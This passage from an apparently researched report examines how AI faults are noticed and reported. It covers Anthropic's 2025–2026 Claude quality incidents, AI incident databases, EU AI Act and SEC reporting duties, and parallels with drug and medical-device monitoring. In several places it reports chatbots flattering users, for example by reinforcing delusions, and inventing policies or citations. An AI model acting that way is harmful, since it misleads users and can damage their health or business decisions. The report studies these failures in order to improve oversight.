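The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third occasionally made a model discard the most likely next word, so the same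 prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users noticed the decline in Claude's output quality, but Anthropic's own tests weren't sensitive enough to detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it find and isolate the first two faults it fixed.

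The complaints were hard to interpret, though. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation in performance. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which led to what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports". A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a server is faulty or the model has made one of its usual mistakes.

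Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with the traffic change because it had no clear way to match online complaints to recent technical changes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback.

Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

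- On 4 March, the company lowered the default effort setting, which affects how long the model reasons before it answers.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its text short, which made the code worse.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but again found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither its staff nor its tests could reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to see, and staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

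Some of the users who complained were experts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She found that Claude had stopped reading several files before making a change and tended to start editing straight away. She linked this to less reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from users rather than reduced it. Later that month, Anthropic confirmed that the lower effort setting and the deletion bug had both made Claude Code worse. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses.

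Very few small firms could produce an analysis like Laurenzo's. Programmers also find out quickly when code doesn't work, whereas a café owner may never learn that a marketing plan was poor.

User feedback had also helped cause the problem. Anthropic lowered the effort setting partly because users had complained about long waits, much as OpenAI had used ratings that sometimes favoured agreeable answers. Both companies responded to something users could easily judge, and made their models worse in a way that was harder to judge.

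The table compares how long six of these faults lasted.

| Fault | What users could notice | Time until the fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Excessive praise and agreement | 4 days |
| Claude Code length limit (2026) | Slightly worse code | 4 days |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers (2025) | Thai or Chinese text in English answers | 8 days |
| Claude Code deletion bug (2026) | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
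| Claude requests sent to wrong servers (2025) | Worse answers to some requests | 30 days |
| Claude Code effort setting (2026) | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |

Providers generally fixed the more obvious faults sooner, although six cases are too few to establish a pattern. The length limit is an exception because Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limit. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop in performance in one of their broader tests.

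### Which faults cause a wave of complaints

A provider that counts complaints will notice a fault only if it adds more than the normal variation. The number of extra complaints is roughly

N × a × c

where N is the number of users, a is the share affected, and c is the share of affected users who complain.

Suppose a provider has 500 million users and receives 100,000 complaints in a typical week, give or take 5,000. A new fault appears, and one in 2,000 affected users complains. If the fault affects everyone, the provider gets 250,000 extra complaints. If it affects 16% of users, there are 40,000 extra, which is still obvious. But if it affects 0.8%, there are only 2,000 extra, well within the normal variation.

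The provider could still detect those 2,000 extra complaints if it knew which users to check. The affected 0.8% of users would normally send about 800 complaints a week, and they are now sending 2,800. This is why it would have helped Anthropic to match complaints with technical changes.

A steady fault is harder to detect this way. If a model has flattered everyone since its launch, the extra 250,000 complaints arrive every week, so the provider sees 350,000 as normal. To notice the fault, the provider would have to read the complaints, rather than just count them, and decide that flattery was a fault. If users can't see the problem, as with a slight bias towards one supplier, c is close to zero and there may be no complaints to read.

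A fault that affects only one firm is even harder for the provider to detect. Even if all 400 of the furniture shop's weekly conversations were faulty, at a complaint rate of one in 2,000 the provider would receive only one complaint every five weeks.

The shop could easily cause such a fault itself. Anthropic's length limit was only two short sentences in a system prompt. If the shop tells its chatbot to keep every answer under 30 words, the chatbot may leave out the exceptions to the returns policy, and no other firm's customers will complain about it. The owner could ask the shop's 30 test questions with and without the instruction. This should reveal a missing exception, but not a general 3% drop in quality, which is about one question in 30.

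Whether a fault affects a firm can also depend on how the firm accesses the model. The 2025 server fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's Bedrock service. The 2026 changes did not affect Claude's API, the interface that other companies use to build products on the model. A shop that rents a chatbot based on Claude could therefore read many complaints about a fault its own chatbot doesn't have, or have a fault that nobody else is complaining about.

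### Where a small business can complain

Rating buttons are the easiest way to report a problem, and unlike app reviews, they can link a complaint to a particular answer. Submitting feedback can also give engineers access to a conversation they might not otherwise be able to read, so an owner should first check it for customers' personal details.

According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The rating doesn't show what went wrong, and someone could give one to an accurate answer they disliked. A written comment makes the rating much more useful. The furniture shop's customers can use only the feedback buttons that its software supplier has added to the chatbot.

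Support tickets allow a fuller explanation, but the person or system that answers may not understand the problem, as happened with Cursor's AI support assistant. Forms for reporting flaws often cover only security vulnerabilities, so they may not suit an owner who wants to report flattery.

Posting in public worked for Claude's users in 2025 and 2026 because many other people had the same problem and could confirm it, and Anthropic was paying attention. In 2026 the company also created an account on X to explain product decisions to developers, and promised to post the same updates on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A café owner's post about one strange answer would probably get much less attention, and the owner may not want customers to know that the café's AI makes mistakes.

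Providers' status pages can help an owner check whether a problem is already known. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a possible issue with three parts of its API. OpenAI warns on the page that its availability figures are averages and that an individual customer's experience may differ. These figures also don't measure the quality of the answers, so a model that flatters everyone can still be available all the time.

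It is hard to tell how often small businesses use these channels or get a useful response. OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's 2026 account don't give the number of complaints, the share that came from businesses or the share that received a reply. They also cover only faults that the companies eventually found. Complaints clearly helped in these cases, but there could be many others in which users complained and nothing happened.

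Anthropic particularly credited people who had used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. A small firm can provide such an example without knowing how the model works. The furniture shop's owner could send the exact question about returns, the chatbot's answer, the real policy, the date and how many times the same error occurred in ten attempts. To report flattery, the owner could send the two conversations in which the assistant gave opposite advice about the same second branch. A café owner who suspects favouritism towards Supplier A would need to send a count of the recommendations.

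## AI incident databases and the legal duty to report

A shop owner who has written up a fault for the provider could also send the report to a public incident database, where other firms might learn from it. In some cases the law may also require a report. Neither public databases nor legally required reports suit the faults small firms are most likely to see.

### How three databases gather their records

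The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit published documents, mostly news articles. Human editors decide whether each document describes a new incident or adds to an existing record. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on its front page was 1828. Incidents are numbered serially and editors sometimes merge records, so this is not an exact count.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor compiles its entries automatically from news articles. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. In early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 when Mengesha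 and colleagues counted them earlier in the year. Many of the hazards are only warnings. Of the nine newest entries, all dated 2 December, six were hazards, including one about Elon Musk saying in interviews that AI could wipe out humanity.

The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is an independent project that accepts controversies as well as harms. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 entries in May 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 657. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged duplicates across all three databases and found 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had not yet reached 1828, so AIAAIC must have supplied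 at least 1,000 incidents that the AI Incident Database lacked.

A small firm can report incidents to both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC asks for a real name on its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, but promises strict confidence. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous submissions. The OECD's monitor did not accept public submissions when Agarwal and Nene examined it.

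### Who sends in the reports

Agarwal and Nene found that the top seven submitters accounted for just over 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The largest, with 23%, was Daniel Atherton, who also writes the database's editorial guidance. Another was "Anonymous", which could be any number of people, and a third was AIAAIC.

The group had grown only slightly by 2026. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and then submit it.

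Neither database has a field for a firm's size, so records from small deployers cannot be counted. The AI Incident Database does name the deployer in each incident. In Agarwal and Nene's data, Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise together accounted for about 24% of incidents. These companies deploy AI to huge numbers of people and journalists watch them closely, so their share is weak evidence that their systems fail more often than those of small firms.

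Deployers sometimes publish the evidence themselves. Of the five newest reports on the front page in November, one was a medical college's notice to patients that their data had been used in AI tools without authorisation, and another was a Japanese city's announcement that its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall. But a bus crash is hard to hide, and a medical college has lawyers and a press office, which a small shop lacks.

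### What kinds of case appear

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 records added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten themes. The largest are scams and impersonation, with 27 records, and political influence, with 25.

Fabrication appears often, but mainly in formal documents that outsiders could read and check. Nineteen records concern errors in legal filings, policy papers, journalism and similar documents, and at least nine of those involve court cases. Others include a South African government paper with fictitious references and the KPMG report with faulty citations.

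Incident databases tend to record flattery by chatbots when the outcome was extreme. According to their titles, two records in the batch concern ChatGPT allegedly reinforcing one man's delusions before a suicide attempt and another man's stalking and threats. An earlier record in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1106*, covers several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced in 2025. Another record in that database includes a Wall Street Journal article about Jacob Irwin, who asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT told him he could bend time. A business owner who asks a chatbot for flaws in a plan to open a second branch may get similarly bad reassurance, but news outlets rarely report the failure of a branch.

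Research on flattery can also lead to a database entry. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) covers studies from MIT and Stanford rather than a single event. Such an entry shows that the problem exists, but it can appear without any user or firm having noticed anything.

The records of manipulation mostly describe people who used AI to deceive someone else, such as scammers who cloned a daughter's voice for a fake kidnapping call, rather than assistants that secretly steered their own users. None of the 122 titles numbered 1471 to 1592 describes a tool quietly favouring one supplier, an assistant flattering someone into a bad business decision or a shop's chatbot inventing a policy.

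About one record in ten in the batch concerns Kosovo, because reports of faked election videos prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. The batch is therefore not a random sample of harm, or even of news coverage. An editor who spent a month reading small-claims decisions might produce a similar cluster of records about small firms.

### Faults that do not qualify as incidents

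The database's rules exclude much of what an attentive firm would notice. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) normally treats a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on, or an invented citation that someone catches in a private draft, as a product error or an "issue", meaning a potential harm. So if the café owner deletes an invented lease clause before sending a letter to the landlord, there is no incident to record. This rule is sensible for a collection of harms, but it means the database can't show how often firms catch mistakes in time.

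The threshold for harm is low, so a customer's loss from the invented 60-day policy could qualify. Harm from flattery is less likely to qualify, because editors ask whether it would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An owner who was already keen on a second branch might have opened it anyway. A slant that shows up only in statistics, without identifiable events, also counts as an issue rather than an incident, so an assistant that recommends Supplier A 60% of the time would not normally get an incident record, even if the café owner had four years of orders to prove it.

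The database's rule on "variants" could help small firms. Variants are separate events that involve the same AI system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. Unlike other incidents, they don't need to have appeared elsewhere first, so a shop could report one without any press coverage. However, the shop would first have to find out which AI system its rented chatbot uses.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

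Suppose the databases recorded three times as many invented refund policies next year. This could happen without any more customers being misled. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes the extent of use, the rate of harm and people's tendency to report it. Roughly:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

If the number of shops with chatbots doubled, the fault rate halved and each fault became three times as likely to reach an incident database, the number of recorded incidents would triple even though the number of misled customers stayed the same.

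The researchers worked through a real example, which was far more serious than a refund. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using figures from OpenAI and other public sources, the researchers estimated the true numbers:

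| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The number of records rose sixfold and total harm rose by about two-thirds, while each conversation became less likely to cause harm. These estimates are rough because they assume other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% chance that use was rising while harm per use was falling.

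News coverage distorts the OECD's count in another way. The same search there returned 77 records for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a lawsuit filed months after an event can look like a new event.

Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues rank sudden, dramatic harms as the most likely, especially when AI is obviously responsible and the victims are vocal, well resourced and English-speaking. Algorithmic bias cases that people take to court have a moderate chance. The least likely are slow, diffuse harms that no institution records, which would include most bad business advice. The themes in OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, give a similar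 impression of what interests the press.

### What companies tell investors

Listed companies have a stronger duty to disclose than a furniture shop does. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this works for AI. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types.

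In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk beforehand or in its next filing, even though a general sentence about inaccurate AI output could count as disclosure. Companies reported the incident itself to investors in only 33 cases (1.7%).

Companies disclosed some kinds of fault much more often than others. Their filings covered most incidents of false or misleading information, the type closest to fabrication. They left out 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, although in most of those a user or outsider had misused the system. They also left out more than half of those involving overreliance and unsafe use, which is probably the type closest to flattery. Companies now disclose a larger share of technical failures, a category that includes false information. Filings left out 61% of these in 2016 to 2019, but only 19% in 2024 to 2026.

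Companies that had provided the AI system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings can omit risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the system without telling the deployer.

These results do not show that the companies broke the law. One misleading answer is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's investors, so Alphabet need not report it. Investor disclosure therefore can't replace fault reporting, because it leaves out small harms to customers and most small firms. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC.

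### Who must report under EU law

The EU AI Act creates a duty to report harm to authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as changed by Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The Act applies to deployers in the EU, and to those elsewhere if people use the AI's output in the EU. A British furniture shop would therefore fall outside the Act unless, for example, its chatbot served customers in Ireland.

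Article 3 counts an AI incident or malfunction as serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Whether an invented fact is a serious incident therefore depends on its consequences, not on how plainly false it is. The word "indirectly" leaves room for argument about how remote those consequences can be. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September.

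The main reporting duties cover only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruiting staff or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

Article 26 requires a firm that deploys a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If the firm has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

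Providers have to look for problems more actively. Article 72 requires them to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Some of the data may come from deployers. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

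Article 73 requires providers to report, and it also applies to a deployer that can't reach the provider. Article 26 separately requires deployers to inform the authority. A small firm therefore can't assume that telling its software supplier is enough. Mengesha and colleagues say that Article 73 covers both providers and deployers, while Allmendinger and colleagues mention only providers.

The July 2026 amendments postponed most of this. The table gives the dates.

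| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and inform (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, but in practice the same dates as Article 26 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, but in practice the same dates as Article 26 |
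| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

Articles 72 and 73 formally apply from a different date because they are in a separate chapter. But they depend on the rules that define high-risk systems, and those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Small firms get some relief, mostly on paperwork, support and fines, and the amendments extended part of it to slightly larger companies. Small providers can use simpler documentation and quality procedures, but must still monitor their systems and report serious incidents. Small deployers have no exemption from Article 26. The maximum fine for a small firm that breaches it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a shop with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined up to €15,000.

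### Three faults at a small firm

Suppose the furniture shop were in Dublin, the postponed rules were in force, and the shop's chatbot told a customer about the 60-day returns policy that doesn't exist. Answering questions about returns is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the chatbot would not be high-risk, and neither the shop nor its supplier would have to report the mistake under Article 26 or 73. This would be true even if misleading a customer breached a fundamental right, as it arguably does, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions consumer protection. The customer may still have a claim against the shop under consumer law, but that dispute could be settled without anyone else being told about the fault.

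The outcome is different if the shop uses a tool that favours one ethnic group when ranking job applicants. Recruitment is on the list, and unlawful discrimination could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. Once the shop identified the problem, it would have to tell the tool's provider and the authority, and the provider would have to report it.

The shop has to identify the bias first, which is difficult. A shop that hires twice a year would need several years of shortlists to become suspicious, but the Act only requires it to keep logs for six months, which might cover just one shortlist. The provider can compare results across all its customers, so its monitoring plan is much more likely to reveal the bias than the shop is to notice it.

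A shop that ranks job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot could become the system's provider in law. Under Article 25, this can happen when a firm changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The owner might then need their own monitoring plan, and would have to report serious incidents directly. Few owners are likely to realise this.

In a third case, an assistant praises the owner's plan for a second branch, the owner borrows to pay for it, and the branch fails. The Act's list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which could include a lender's tool, but not an assistant that advises the borrower. Because the owner used the assistant for the business, the owner is also the deployer, and nobody else at the firm is in a position to notice the harm and report it.

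If the assistant runs on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, the model's provider has its own duty to report serious incidents. Losing a business might count as serious harm to property. But someone would have to show that the flattery led to the loan, and the provider would have to hear about it. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The ban probably does not cover flattery that a model picked up by accident in training, and it does not create a duty to report.

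The law would require a small firm to report a biased hiring tool, which it is unlikely to detect by itself, but not a refund policy invented by its AI system, which it would recognise at once. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent serious harm, but it means that better compliance would add few reports of everyday fabrication or flattery.

The public might not see the reports that firms do make, because the reports go to authorities and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the Act does not require anyone to combine or publish them. A café owner choosing a hiring tool might not find out that other firms had already reported it for bias.

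American state laws on frontier AI do not cover small deployers, so a café in Chicago whose assistant invents a lease clause has nothing to report under them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a handful of frontier developers. Their reporting rules cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. An Illinois law that also takes effect in January 2027 is likewise aimed at large frontier developers.

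## Field reporting in medicine, aviation and computer security

Doctors can report a suspected drug reaction through an established system, but a café owner who catches an AI system inventing a lease clause has no obvious place to report it. Medicine, aviation and computer security have collected reports from the field for decades, and their results give some idea of how much misbehaviour a similar system for AI would detect.

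### Most drug reactions go unreported

A spontaneous report is one that a user or professional sends unprompted. If a patient develops a rash after starting a new tablet, the doctor can report it to the national regulator without proving that the tablet caused it. Regulators need these reports because a typical trial is too small to reveal rare harm. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure is still compatible with a rate of one in 1,000.

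Most adverse drug reactions never reach the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and compared the number found with the number reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

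Doctors fail to report even some obvious drug reactions, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin come away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, of which about 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. But it also cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report, so low reporting is not inevitable.

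The rate also depends on the type of reaction. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital records with reports to the regulator for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A figure above 100% suggests the hospital records were incomplete too. Under-reporting seemed less severe for fatal reactions.

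The 94% combines reactions that nobody recognised with those that somebody recognised but didn't report. A Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, suggests that recognition matters a lot. Of the 55 health professionals who had never reported a reaction, 78% said they would have reported one if they had suspected it. Of the 77 who had reported at least once, only 51% said they always reported their suspicions. People may overstate how conscientious they are, so the true shares could be lower.

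These figures make the earlier guess about shops look reasonable. In that example, owners recognised 30% of the faults they read and reported 5% of those, or 1.5% of the faults they read. Doctors report about 6% of reactions, even with medical training, a reporting form and a regulator that wants their reports.

### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Some drug injuries are so unusual that a few alert doctors can identify the cause. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. Some of their babies had severely shortened or missing limbs, a condition so rare that most doctors had never seen it. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked the defects to the drug. The manufacturer withdrew thalidomide from the German market that November, but by then it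 had harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. The World Health Organization later set up an international programme to monitor drug reactions, as *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* recounts.

The harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was much harder to detect because the drug caused more heart attacks among people already fairly likely to have one. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial in which patients taking rofecoxib had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.8 for those taking a placebo. A doctor with 50 such patients would see roughly one extra event every three years, and could not tell it apart from those that would have happened anyway.

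An earlier trial had also found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. Researchers led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then studied the records of about 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers. They found that serious heart disease was more common among those on rofecoxib than among those on a similar drug, celecoxib.

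Fabricated citations resemble the thalidomide case because lawyers rarely cite a case that does not exist unless an AI invented it, so one alert opponent can identify both the fault and its probable cause. Harm from sycophancy is harder to trace, as it was with rofecoxib, because businesses often fail for other reasons. Suppose 20% of second branches normally close within two years, and flattering advice raises that to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 branches whose owners had received flattering advice and 1,100 whose owners had not. The furniture shop's owner will probably open only one second branch, which is too few to detect the difference.

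The comparison with rofecoxib is a little too pessimistic, though. A doctor can't examine a tablet to find out whether it caused a particular heart attack, but an owner can ask an assistant about the same plan from opposite standpoints. This would show whether the assistant tends to flatter, even if nobody could prove that flattery caused the branch to close.

An owner is also in a worse position than a doctor to notice problems. A doctor can compare many patients on the same drug, while an owner, like a patient, sees only how the assistant behaves in their own case.

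### How regulators screen pooled reports

Once a regulator has thousands of reports, it can look for problems that turn up unusually often with one product. One common method is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose an organisation collects complaints about AI systems and has 400 about one chatbot, of which 30 mention invented policies. It also has 6,000 complaints about all other systems, of which 60 mention invented policies. The ratio is:

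(30 / 400) ÷ (60 / 6,000) = 7.5% ÷ 1% = 7.5

Invented policies therefore make up 7.5 times as large a share of complaints about this chatbot as of complaints about other systems. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.9 to 11.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This result would easily meet a common drug-safety rule for when to investigate, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test that suggests the excess is not just chance.

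The ratio doesn't show that the chatbot invents policies 7.5 times as often as other systems. Nobody knows how many conversations produced the 400 complaints. Shops may use this chatbot mainly to answer questions about returns, while people use the other systems to write emails. News coverage could also prompt customers to report one chatbot's invented policies and not another's. Some reports may be wrong, or several may describe the same event.

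Unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If a login failure caused another 1,600 complaints about the same chatbot, only 30 of the 2,000 complaints would be about invented policies. The ratio would fall to 1.5, below the usual threshold, even though the chatbot was inventing as many policies as before.

The method is even less useful for a fault that every system shares. If all chatbots flattered their users equally and users complained about each one at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 however many complaints there were. The ratio can reveal an unusually sycophantic system only if users recognise flattery and report it.

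Anyone can examine the American drug reports. The FDA publishes potential signals of serious risks that it finds in them, and in March 2026 it replaced several older databases with a single public one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new database adds reports in near real time, lets users compare products, and carries a warning that reports may be inaccurate or unverified. Only the provider of an AI system can normally see the complaints made through its feedback buttons, so outsiders can't calculate a ratio for them.

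### Searching records without waiting for reports

Active surveillance means searching routine records for harm without waiting for reports. The FDA's Sentinel system does this with insurance claims and health records covering more than 100 million Americans. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format but keep control of them. When the FDA has a question about a drug, it sends them all the same program to run, and they return summary results.

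This way, analysts can find harm that no doctor has suspected. For example, they can compare heart attacks among people who started two different painkillers, without anyone filling in a form. But the people who take one drug may be older or sicker than those who take the other, so analysts have to adjust for these differences as well as they can. They can also miss harm that never appears in a medical record or an insurance claim.

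AI providers have part of what they would need for a similar system. Anthropic's classifier, for example, looked for sycophancy in conversations without waiting for users to complain. But a provider usually sees only the advice, not what happened afterwards, while Sentinel's records can show both the prescription and the later heart attack. To learn whether flattery harms businesses, someone would have to link conversations to later sales or closures, which would raise serious privacy problems. Leaving the data where it is, as Sentinel does, might help if accounting software companies and AI providers were willing to take part.

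Health care is the most likely place for this to happen first, because it already records outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes using statistical tests to decide when an AI tool's performance has changed enough to require action, so that the decision depends less on personal impressions.

Active surveillance can also show how much spontaneous reporting misses. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022), Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who work for a maker of eye medicines, compared the number of spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 doses in an active study. An AI provider could make the same comparison with conversations. If reviewers found invented policies in 100 of every 10,000 conversations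 with shops' chatbots, and the provider received one report per 10,000, it would know that about 1% of the faults were being reported. It could then tell whether a week with few reports meant fewer faults or less reporting.

### Medical devices that use AI

Thousands of clinics use medical devices they did not build, some of which contain AI. The FDA collects reports about these devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which it planned to move into the new system by the end of May 2026.

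According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning about it. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They need not report malfunctions, and doctors' offices have none of these duties.

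American law therefore requires the least of the smallest users, whereas the EU AI Act does not exempt small deployers of high-risk systems. The American approach seems sensible if manufacturers learn about problems in other ways, such as through customer complaints, which they have to evaluate. But if a doctor stops using a device without complaining, the manufacturer may have nothing to evaluate.

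In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices, but fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most concerned either a system for identifying microbes or a blood glucose monitor. These two products may not be the least safe, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device and the two products' manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

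*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also found few reports, with only 52 of 903 devices appearing in MAUDE. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903. For 22 of those 43, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a manufacturer's safety notice on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. The manufacturers may have discovered these faults themselves, or the researchers, who searched by product and company name, may have missed some reports and notices.

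The reports that do exist often lack basic information. In Babic and colleagues' sample, none gave the location of the event and 32% gave no date. There was no record of whether the reporter was a health professional in 73% of them, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The maker of the glucose monitor sometimes tried to follow up, but users did not respond or refused to help. An AI provider that receives a complaint about "wrong dates" from an anonymous reviewer has much the same difficulty.

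MAUDE's categories are a worse problem for subtle faults, because each report describes a malfunction, an injury or a death. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the results, just as the café owner has to count recommendations to discover that an assistant favours Supplier A.

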